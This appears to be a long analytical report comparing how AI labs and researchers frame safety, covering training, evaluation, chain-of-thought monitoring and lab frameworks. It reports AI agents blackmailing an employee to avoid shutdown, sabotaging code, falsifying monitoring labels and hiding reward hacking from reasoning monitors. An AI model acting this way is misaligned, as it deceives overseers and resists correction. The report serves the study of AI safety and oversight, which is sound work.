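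Karnofsky's lab mice problem, which he described in 2022, was that few AI systems then seemed to deceive or manipulate their supervisors, so researchers who wanted to study deception were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. He expected this to be temporary, and researchers can now study deception and sabotage in ordinary commercial models. He also worried that by the time this became possible, companies would be copying such systems and using them for everything, including AI research, which would leave little time to learn from them, and much of this has happened.

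Karnofsky's last comparison is to first contact with extraterrestrials. If AI systems become far more capable than people, they may cooperate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless, or alter their own internal workings to mislead anyone who examines them. Karnofsky isn't confident either way, but he argues that if they do, methods that work on roughly human-level systems could fail without anyone noticing.

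He ties these worries together with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another AI risk researcher. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money, but all three kinds can do well at the interview.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that models have hidden aims and behave well in tests to protect those aims. Real models don't always behave this way. Gemini models, for instance, sometimes misbehave in a test after reasoning that the situation is contrived, and this reasoning can make them misbehave more. Testers therefore can't assume that models misbehave more often in real use than in tests. But they still need to know how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour in real use, and for that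 purpose an error in an unknown direction is hardly better than one that makes models look safer than they are.

### Grown more than designed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, holds a version of the research view. He explained it in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers choose a training method, then repeat a simple adjustment step many times using an enormous amount of compute. Researchers can find small mechanisms in the resulting system, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they have no fully understandable description of its overall behaviour. He therefore calls the study of such systems largely an experimental science. OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but its largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise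 the company and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Such surprises are a normal part of work at the frontier of AI, though Byrnes's old colleagues would have taken them as bad news.

Pachocki adds that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. An AI can also become very useful or very dangerous by beating people at enough things, even if not at everything. So a lab may find it hard to say how capable its own model is, let alone how safe.

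He argues that because this kind of intelligence develops differently from human intelligence, nobody can assume that it follows human principles or extends a principle to new cases as a person would. He divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to achieve the goal people set, which includes working out what they want and knowing whose instructions take priority. Value alignment means that the AI holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflict, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when somebody is trying to manipulate it.

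An agent whose task is to make a company's software run faster lacks goal alignment if it falsifies the speed measurements. If it really does want to speed up the software, it might find a colleague's password that would let it finish sooner. Whether it leaves the password alone, without any instruction about passwords, depends on value alignment. Pachocki admits that the boundary between the two is blurry, since an agent that cared about the company's goals would also care how it achieved them. Goal alignment has mattered a great deal in practice, but he means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of the research.

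Value alignment would largely make up for an incomplete specification, because it is supposed to guide a model in situations its instructions don't cover. But this depends on generalisation, meaning how a model extends what it learned in training to situations outside it. Pachocki calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment. More capable models work with more abstract concepts, in environments less like the ones they trained in. Those environments also keep changing, as models increasingly have to deal with other AIs. As in the King Lear problem, future models will also have to keep human values whether or not they believe people are watching.

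Labs mainly use two kinds of alignment training, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each:

- During reinforcement learning, a grader (usually another AI) compares the model's actions with a written specification or constitution and rewards it accordingly. This can work very well in the average case. It is brittle because it relies on the situations that the training covered. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training.
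- The other approach uses what the model picked up in pre-training. Developers write documents that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has read about. Further training can undo this. If a lab pushes such a model hard enough towards very difficult objectives, it may learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they permit whatever the objective requires.

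He says that OpenAI invests heavily in both, and that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore argues that checking by experiment whether alignment methods have worked is at present arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

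Engineers have often built things without a theory of how they work. They had working steam engines well before physicists could explain them, though some of those engines exploded. As with Barak's examples of companies and software, this approach works only while failures are survivable. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on how to control what AI systems want, calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes", which is similar to Byrnes's point about getting AGI right the first time.

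### Training against a test

In its 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic closely examined one failure of generalisation by placing models in fictional dilemmas as autonomous agents. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Models often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had deliberately left the models no ethical way to reach their goals, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use, so the results don't show how often a deployed model would do this.

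In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. They concluded that such behaviour came mostly from a gap in safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar role as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in stories do. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

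The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tested it on three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The examples helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better:

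| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model in the last row was trained on conversations in which a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. None of these conversations put an AI in a dilemma. Training on them produced the same score with one twenty-eighth of the text.

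Scores on the three scenarios don't measure general behavior, so Kutasov and colleagues also compared the last two models using a separate automated audit that looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test produced an excellent test score but did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice did best in the audit. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on artificial dilemmas. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

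By training a model on cases similar to those in a test, a lab can reduce a measured failure almost to zero without fixing the underlying problem. The test also becomes less useful, because a low failure rate is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in other cases. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, though they consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak.

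But *Teaching Claude Why* also counts against the most pessimistic form of the research view. Some training carried over to very different situations, and the researchers found it without a theory, by trying many datasets and checking each on tests kept separate from training. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This improvement survived later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless. Anthropic now follows much the same procedure as standard practice, and it resembles ordinary engineering. Researchers find the cause of a problem, test their explanation, choose a remedy that works on held-out tests, and watch what happens in a full training run.

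The researchers can't say in advance what will work. When they made the advice conversations, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. They don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats do. They also can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some scenario they haven't tried, and they describe aligning superintelligent models as still unsolved.

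Researchers keep finding failures in new scenarios. A year after the blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more in models from several developers: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI, and coaching whistleblowers.

### Reading a model's reasoning

If tests can't cover every situation, a lab can try to watch how a model thinks. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's main bet for checking alignment has been to monitor this text. Pachocki explains that the lab rewards the model for its final results and never rewards or punishes the working itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions from people reading it. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the chain of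 thought from users. It wanted to avoid future pressure to make the text presentable, and also to stop competitors from training on it.

A lab can easily break this arrangement. In one Google training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

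If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though silent cheating had roughly quadrupled. In the formula above, $d$ rose and $q$ fell.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the penalty probably caused the change, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the model's thoughts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the post that accompanied the report, gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule goes against an engineer's instinct to train away a visible fault.

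The method may weaken even for a lab that never makes this mistake. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other AIs, many of which the lab has to supervise. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pre-training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

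A lab can also miss such a change because nobody has built the test for it yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its chain of thought better than any of the newer models he compared it with in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the benchmark didn't exist.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same trend across the industry. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which the institute published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. In December the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

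This is the most worrying step for the engineering view, because the same progress that makes a model more useful can reduce how much of it a lab can see. Aircraft inspectors don't have this problem, since their instruments don't get worse as aircraft get faster. Pachocki doesn't think the difficulties are insurmountable. He hopes researchers can learn how different training objectives affect the chain of thought, and can combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. He still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

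### Whether AI can judge safety research

Pachocki doubts that people will soon find a theory of generalisation by themselves, so a lot depends on whether AI can help. OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company is aiming for March 2028.

AI agents are already good at reducing failures that a benchmark measures, as the Anthropic study with 28 human researchers found. Research on an unsolved problem also requires deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, without a benchmark to settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and comparing the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a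 human.

Guessing would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, it would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November 2026, none improved on that model's score. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The experts' labels can be wrong about which research will succeed, and a human score of 77% shows that experts often disagree. A model could conceivably lose marks for being right before the experts are. But a lab that wanted to rely on AI's judgement would need some evidence that the judgement is good, and *TASTE* provides none. Until such evidence exists, people have to choose the questions and evaluate the answers, which limits how fast the research can go.

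### What ordinary development has contributed

The best reply to the research view is that many useful advances in safety came from building better models. If safety required a separate science, one would expect the advances to have come from that science. Learning from human feedback turned models that merely continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and monitoring reasoning became possible because developers had taught models to reason in words. *Teaching Claude Why* is another example, since Anthropic was repairing faults it had found while training a commercial model. Google DeepMind's main team for extreme risks has also moved in this direction and now focuses more on getting its work into production, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

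Pachocki accepts the history and uses the same two examples, human feedback and the monitoring of reasoning. He says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". The concession matters because it suggests that a safety team working far from the most capable models would miss much of what is important.

He doesn't accept that ordinary development will therefore be enough. He warns that progress in alignment that generalises may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, and he wants labs to direct their increasingly automated research towards new insights, algorithms and theories for safety. He also thinks they must build safety cases for more capable systems step by step.

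His examples support this caution. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of learning from human feedback in 2017, partly because they worried about goals that people can't write down, so it was hardly a by-product of commercial work. It also created new problems, including some of the flattery in chatbots. Reasoning models made monitoring possible, but OpenAI had to choose to leave the reasoning unsupervised, even though this made the product somewhat worse. Further progress in the models is now weakening the monitoring. "Intertwined" describes this well, because general progress produced tools that some people deliberately used for safety, and more progress may make those tools unusable.

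### How much longer labs can scale at full speed

Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants today's voluntary frameworks to become mandatory conditions for further development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

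Pachocki isn't asking labs to stop, and he doesn't say how long "much longer" is. He sees a reason to continue because he expects other people's AI systems to become dangerous, above all in computer security, and thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and respond to attacks in real time. Kahn finds this reasoning circular, because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki proposes to use AI to strengthen alignment and monitoring, and also to coordinate a slowdown where confidence in them is lacking.

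Whether this is coherent depends on the order of events. A lab can use a model for defence once it has good evidence that the model is aligned. But if it needs the next model to get that evidence, the lab has to train the next model without the evidence. In a companion post published the same day and quoted by Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged this gap, writing that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself and stays aligned.

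Pachocki has a commercial reason to sound more confident than this, which makes his doubts more credible. He still directs OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes the company can't stay at the frontier any other way. He says that greatly accelerating this research may not be the right collective choice, especially in the short term, but that the current path leads there.

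## How the labs' own documents describe safety

Pachocki's essay gives the research view as OpenAI's chief scientist sees it. When a lab writes as a company, it also has customers, regulators and possible recruits in mind, and it may describe safety differently. Six labs have published general statements of their approach:

- Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from March 2023, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals that the company last revised on 19 October 2026
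- the founding statement of Safe Superintelligence, a lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two colleagues on 19 June 2024, according to Fortune (2024)
- *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), which Google DeepMind published in April 2025
- OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the 2025 post in which the company also explained iterative deployment
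- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August 2025, and a later version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), from June 2026 (xAI makes the Grok models)
- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026

Safe Superintelligence's statement and Meta's framework have different purposes. The statement is about 220 words long and is also a job advertisement, so there is no reason to expect a release test in it. The framework is 44 pages long and guides decisions about particular models.

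Chinese labs are harder to include. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the companies' safety frameworks. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a framework for each of five Western labs but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Z.ai's nearest equivalent is the material it published with its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

### One objective or two

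OpenAI writes in a post that it treats safety "as a science", which mainly means measuring risks in standard ways, running experiments, and learning from systems in use instead of relying on theory alone. It adds that safety is harder to optimise than skills such as solving maths problems because it depends on context and is harder to measure. OpenAI hopes to learn how to "optimize safety and capability under a unified objective".

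OpenAI doesn't define this objective. In a simple version, the lab would train its model to maximise

$$J = C + \lambda S$$

where $C$ is a capability score, $S$ is a safety score and $\lambda$ is the number of capability points that one point of safety is worth. Suppose that $\lambda = 2$. A model that scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety gets $80 + 180 = 260$. A model that scores 95 and 84 gets 263 and wins, although it is less safe. The lab could instead treat safety as a limit, and look for the most capable model with a safety score of at least, say, 88. It would then choose the first model.

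Engineers routinely make trade-offs like $J$, as when car makers weigh crash protection against fuel use. But the sum is only useful if $S$ measures safety well, since otherwise training on it invites reward hacking. OpenAI says it does not yet fully understand how capabilities, safety and alignment are related, so the unified objective is itself a research problem. OpenAI also keeps some limits, referring readers to its safety framework for release decisions. A combined objective in training wouldn't have to replace a minimum standard at release.

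In 2023 Anthropic divided its research into three areas, a division that fits less well with a single objective. "Capabilities" research makes models better at any kind of task, and includes work on efficiency. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods work and whether they will still work on more capable models. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which looks for weaknesses in them. If a lab trained its models directly on alignment science's measurements, it could lose an independent check, much as Google did in the training run where a penalty reached the model's written reasoning.

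Anthropic can count work as safety research even when it also has commercial value. It includes RLHF, which made models worth more money, because later alignment methods built on it.

Safe Superintelligence plans to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Checking whether the company stays within that limit would require a scale for comparing the two, which it doesn't offer.

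At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues discuss trade-offs openly in one area of research, which they call safer design patterns. An agent that checks with its user before every important and irreversible action is safer but slower. A model that explores less during training is less likely to discover reward hacking, but also less likely to find creative solutions. They want to measure these trade-offs and look for designs that improve both safety and performance. On this part of the problem, their view is close to the engineering view.

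Meta comes closest to listing safety as one product property among several. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a Meta post for the general public, lists reliability, security and user protections together. In its framework, Meta also wants to weigh a model's benefits when deciding how to develop and release the model, though it admits that benefits are as hard to quantify as risks.

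### Which problems the labs call unsolved

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. But it didn't claim to know how hard the problem would turn out to be, and described three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, people can't control systems much more capable than themselves, and a safety lab's useful role is to collect evidence of this and warn others.

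The engineering view is roughly right in the optimistic scenario but disastrous in the pessimistic one, so Anthropic treated the choice between the views as a research question. It warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until AI systems become very powerful. It therefore assumed that it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

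Shah and colleagues sort AI risks by type of harm. In misuse, a person uses the AI to do damage. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. A mistake is harm that the AI causes without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact.

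They leave mistakes to standard safety engineering, on the grounds that its practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They leave structural risks mostly to new norms and institutions. The remaining risks are misuse and misalignment, which both involve an adversary.

The table of contents gives a rough idea of where Google DeepMind's researchers see open questions. Of the 93 pages between the introduction and the conclusion, the chapter on misalignment takes up about 38, the chapter on misuse 14, and the discussion of mistakes two. The page counts reflect what the researchers had to explain at length, and the company may divide its staff quite differently.

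For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages and fixing what goes wrong. They reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. One of their examples, which Byrnes also uses, is the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to rule this out by calculation because they couldn't wait to see whether it happened.

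No comparable calculation exists for AI. Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". They write that interpretability still needs "basic science" before it can, for example, catch a misaligned model that passes its tests. They also need a way to supervise work that people can't evaluate. One idea is to have two copies of a model show a human judge flaws in each other's answers.

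Yet they choose their research much as an engineer on a deadline would. They think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that a lab can add to its current training process at short notice. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. They think longer-term work, such as formal methods and a science of deep learning, is worth funding, but they leave it out of their main plan.

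This plan depends on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. They think progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI may speed up research. So they expect to be able to test their methods on each generation of models, but perhaps with very little time between generations.

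xAI is less specific. In both versions of its framework, it calls the exact scenarios for losing control of AI speculative and difficult to specify. In 2025 xAI aimed to measure worrying tendencies such as deception and reduce them "through careful engineering". In the next sentence it admitted that sound, realistic evaluations were hard to build, partly because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. That is one of the main arguments for the research view, and xAI put it directly after a promise of engineering.

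xAI also writes, in both versions, that its models naturally tend to refuse malicious requests without any training data about safety. It calls this "incidental alignment". OpenAI, by contrast, is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", since lessons from one model may not apply to the next. The two statements are compatible, because xAI describes refusals in its current models and OpenAI is thinking about future ones. xAI doesn't rely on this tendency alone and is developing further training methods. Still, a lab that believes good behaviour comes naturally has less reason to ask where it comes from.

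Meta treats measurement as the main unsolved problem. It calls evaluation "a nascent science" and therefore doesn't apply one fixed set of evaluations to every model. It also considers its loss-of-control scenarios to be at an early stage. Its general list of research areas consists of better evaluations, more safeguards, and better monitoring after release, all of which would help Meta detect or contain bad behaviour. The list doesn't include research on how training gives a model its goals, which Pachocki and *Teaching Claude Why* treat as the central question.

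OpenAI ends its 2025 post by admitting that it doesn't "even have all the questions". It believes that more intelligent models can help align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but says nobody has proved this. *An Alien Mind* is more specific about what is missing: a theory of how models generalise.

### Tests, deadlines and money

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless," and that it had little attachment to its own plans. Since February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), came into effect, it has published a roadmap of goals with target dates. Anthropic hopes that making the dates public will act as a "forcing function" and get its departments to work together.

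On 19 October 2026 Anthropic closed one of these goals as complete and withdrew another. The completed goal was to build an internal red team, which took the form of an automated system that attacks Anthropic's own safeguards. The system had to find more substantial flaws than the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to break the safeguards. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic finished more than two months before its target date.

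The withdrawn goal, listed under the heading "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was about alignment. Anthropic had done most of what it planned. It kept the constitution public, measured models against it, and used interpretability in its assessments. To test its arguments that Claude is aligned, it studied models deliberately trained to misbehave, though less extensively than it had intended. It also searched a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. It found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a later rerun flagged nothing.

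Anthropic then retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. It has promised to publish more of its thinking and to keep the public constitution up to date, but it hasn't replaced the goal. Of the five remaining goals with target dates, two concern policy and the others cover security, investigations of misuse, and monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI development. The monitoring should also catch misbehaving models, but none of the five goals is about making models aligned.

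Anthropic could tell when it had met the red-teaming goal because it had to outperform the bounties. The alignment goal consisted largely of activities, and Anthropic could complete them all without learning whether its models were aligned. When the search of the training data found nothing, the data may have been fine, or the search may have missed the kind of problem that matters. A better-chosen goal might have avoided this, and one pair of goals can't prove that alignment has no useful milestones. But Anthropic still doesn't know which milestones to set after years of thought, which fits the view that safety is a research problem.

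Anthropic can also move its dates. In May 2026 it postponed part of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September to free people and equipment for more urgent security work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the February version, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. A date that Anthropic can change is only a weak commitment, but the lab logs each change with a reason, so outsiders can at least see when a date slips.

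xAI's 2025 framework had no roadmap, but it did set two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In nines, these limits are 1.3 and 0.3.

xAI's two numerical thresholds were undemanding, but anyone with access to the model could have checked the MASK result. xAI dropped both numbers in the June 2026 version. It now releases a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", with a safety margin and after considering all the evidence. That judgement may well be more careful than a single benchmark score, but outsiders can no longer see how much risk xAI accepts.

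Meta moved towards numerical criteria in the same year, giving examples such as a score of at least 40% on MASK once a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. At its highest level of risk, the instruction changed from "Stop" in the 2025 version to "Develop with Mitigations", so development can continue if Meta has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The old wording allowed for a danger that nobody knew how to control, whereas the new wording puts more weight on finding a control that works, which is what one would expect if safety is routine engineering.

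None of these labs reserves a specific amount of money or compute for safety in these documents. Meta comes closest by making its Chief AI Officer responsible for giving the Director of Alignment and Risk "sufficient" people, money and compute. OpenAI is exploring ways to use compute to improve alignment directly, but doesn't say how much compute it will use. Safe Superintelligence says that its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure, which is a claim about incentives more than about a budget.

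### Wording that fits both views

The words "science" and "engineering" in these documents are a poor guide to which view a lab holds. OpenAI calls safety a science but describes a cycle of measuring, releasing and correcting that LeCun could accept. Safe Superintelligence expects to succeed through both "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs". Meta says publicly that its safety work "will never be done", which fits both LeCun's view of safety as endless refinement and the view that it is a scientific problem with no solution in sight.

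OpenAI also borrows from safety engineering. It cites aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars as models for using several layers of defence, and it tests the layers separately and together. But layering is only one of many practices in those industries, and Robinson complained that he met nobody at OpenAI who had worked in them.

Regulation also makes labs sound alike. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI decide whether a model's "systemic" (very large-scale) risks are acceptable before they go ahead. xAI's 2026 framework, which cites the code, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both have sections on "systemic risk analysis" and "systemic risk acceptance determination". The two labs describe safety quite differently elsewhere, and they probably share these headings because they have the same regulator. The code may also explain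 why xAI replaced its numbers with the word "acceptable". If so, the change is weak evidence of what xAI believes.

Some labs write differently for different readers. In a public post in April 2026, Meta said its evaluations "confirm" that its model Muse Spark lacks the autonomy needed to escape human control. In the framework it published with that post, Meta wrote that it needed more research before it could assess this kind of risk rigorously. Both statements can be true if Muse Spark is far below the dangerous level, because a rough test can be enough to show that. But someone who read only the post would think Meta had a mature test.

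At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues write at length about what they don't know. The company's safety framework also leaves a good deal to judgement, even though it is meant for routine decisions about particular models. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Google DeepMind to make the framework's thresholds measurable and to clarify who can halt a release.

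OpenAI's website has separate news pages for safety, research, products, engineering and security. In November 2026 the nine latest items on the *Safety* page included new protections for teenagers, a report on deceptive influence operations and an update to the Model Spec. OpenAI had labelled six of the nine "Safety", one "Product", one "Security" and one "Publication", but none "Research". The "Security" item was about detecting misaligned models and came closest to the problems in *An Alien Mind*. These labels are an editor's choices and don't show how OpenAI organises the work, but a visitor to the page would mostly see safety as the protection of current products.

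### Where model reports put safety

Labs also publish technical reports on individual models. Their coverage of safety ranges from a whole document to one line in a list of benchmarks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports separately from their product announcements, such as the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 and the safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon. For smaller updates, OpenAI may publish only an addendum, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. It keeps these documents on a website devoted to deployment safety. A separate report leaves room to discuss failed tests and doubts, but people who read the product announcement can easily miss it.

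Meta has used two formats in one year. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* deals first with catastrophic risks and the evidence behind the launch decision, then with content safety and general behaviour. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) drops "safety" from the title, but it still begins with the model's risk, safety and behaviour, and Meta's preparedness, alignment and security teams wrote it. According to the report, the model reached the "high risk" level before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Counting titles that mention safety would therefore suggest a decline that the contents don't support.

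Chinese labs' reports often put efficiency first. Speed and cost are the main results in both Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *GLM-5* describes a way for the model to use less computation on unimportant parts of a text, and a training system that keeps its chips busier. *DeepSeek-V4* is subtitled "Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence". Its appendix compares the cost of two ways of searching for information, and compares the model's Chinese writing with that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

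These labs do some safety work. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek may see reward hacking mainly as a defect that makes its agents less useful, but work on it is still relevant to alignment.

*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, lists CyberGym, a test of skill at finding security flaws, among the benchmarks for coding agents and office work. A high score helps sell the model, but it also suggests a risk, because the same skill helps criminals. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public, anyone can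 run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used its two-week restriction to run a safety evaluation with security partners, then released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai took the engineering view by treating a dangerous capability as something to check before release, but it can't withdraw the weights to fix a serious problem found later.

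The labs' main documents compare as follows:

| Lab and date | Safety and capability | Unsolved problem | Test of completion | Deadline | Reserved budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Separate kinds of research | Making very powerful AI behave well | None | None | None |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Together, with safety "ahead" | Building safe superintelligence | None | None | None |
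| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind), April 2025 | Trade-offs to measure and improve | Supervising AI beyond human ability; interpretability | None; a research agenda | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One objective, as a hope | Measuring safety; aligning superintelligence | Left to its safety framework | None | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Minimum standards for release | Realistic evaluations | Two numerical limits | None | None |
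| Meta, April 2026 | Risks weighed with benefits | Evaluation; loss-of-control scenarios | Low enough remaining risk; example scores | None | "Sufficient", no figure |
| xAI, June 2026 | Minimum standards for release | Realistic evaluations | "Acceptable" risk | None | None |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | Hacking test among the benchmarks | Unclear | Safety evaluation before releasing weights | Two weeks | Unclear |
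| Anthropic, October 2026 | Separate safety goals | Which alignment goals to set | For some goals | Yes, but not for alignment | None |

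## Who is responsible: a separate team, the research division or everyone

Meta's framework names a Director of Alignment and Risk, and an executive who must give that director enough people and compute. Few labs say as clearly in public who does what. Labs have tried three arrangements: a separate safety team, safety work inside the research division, and safety as everyone's job.

The GPT-4o update that flattered users is a useful case for comparing the three arrangements. Some testers felt that something was off, and other OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, but the company launched the update anyway. A good arrangement gets such a warning early to someone who can delay the release, and makes clear who is responsible for a failure.

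### What happens to a warning

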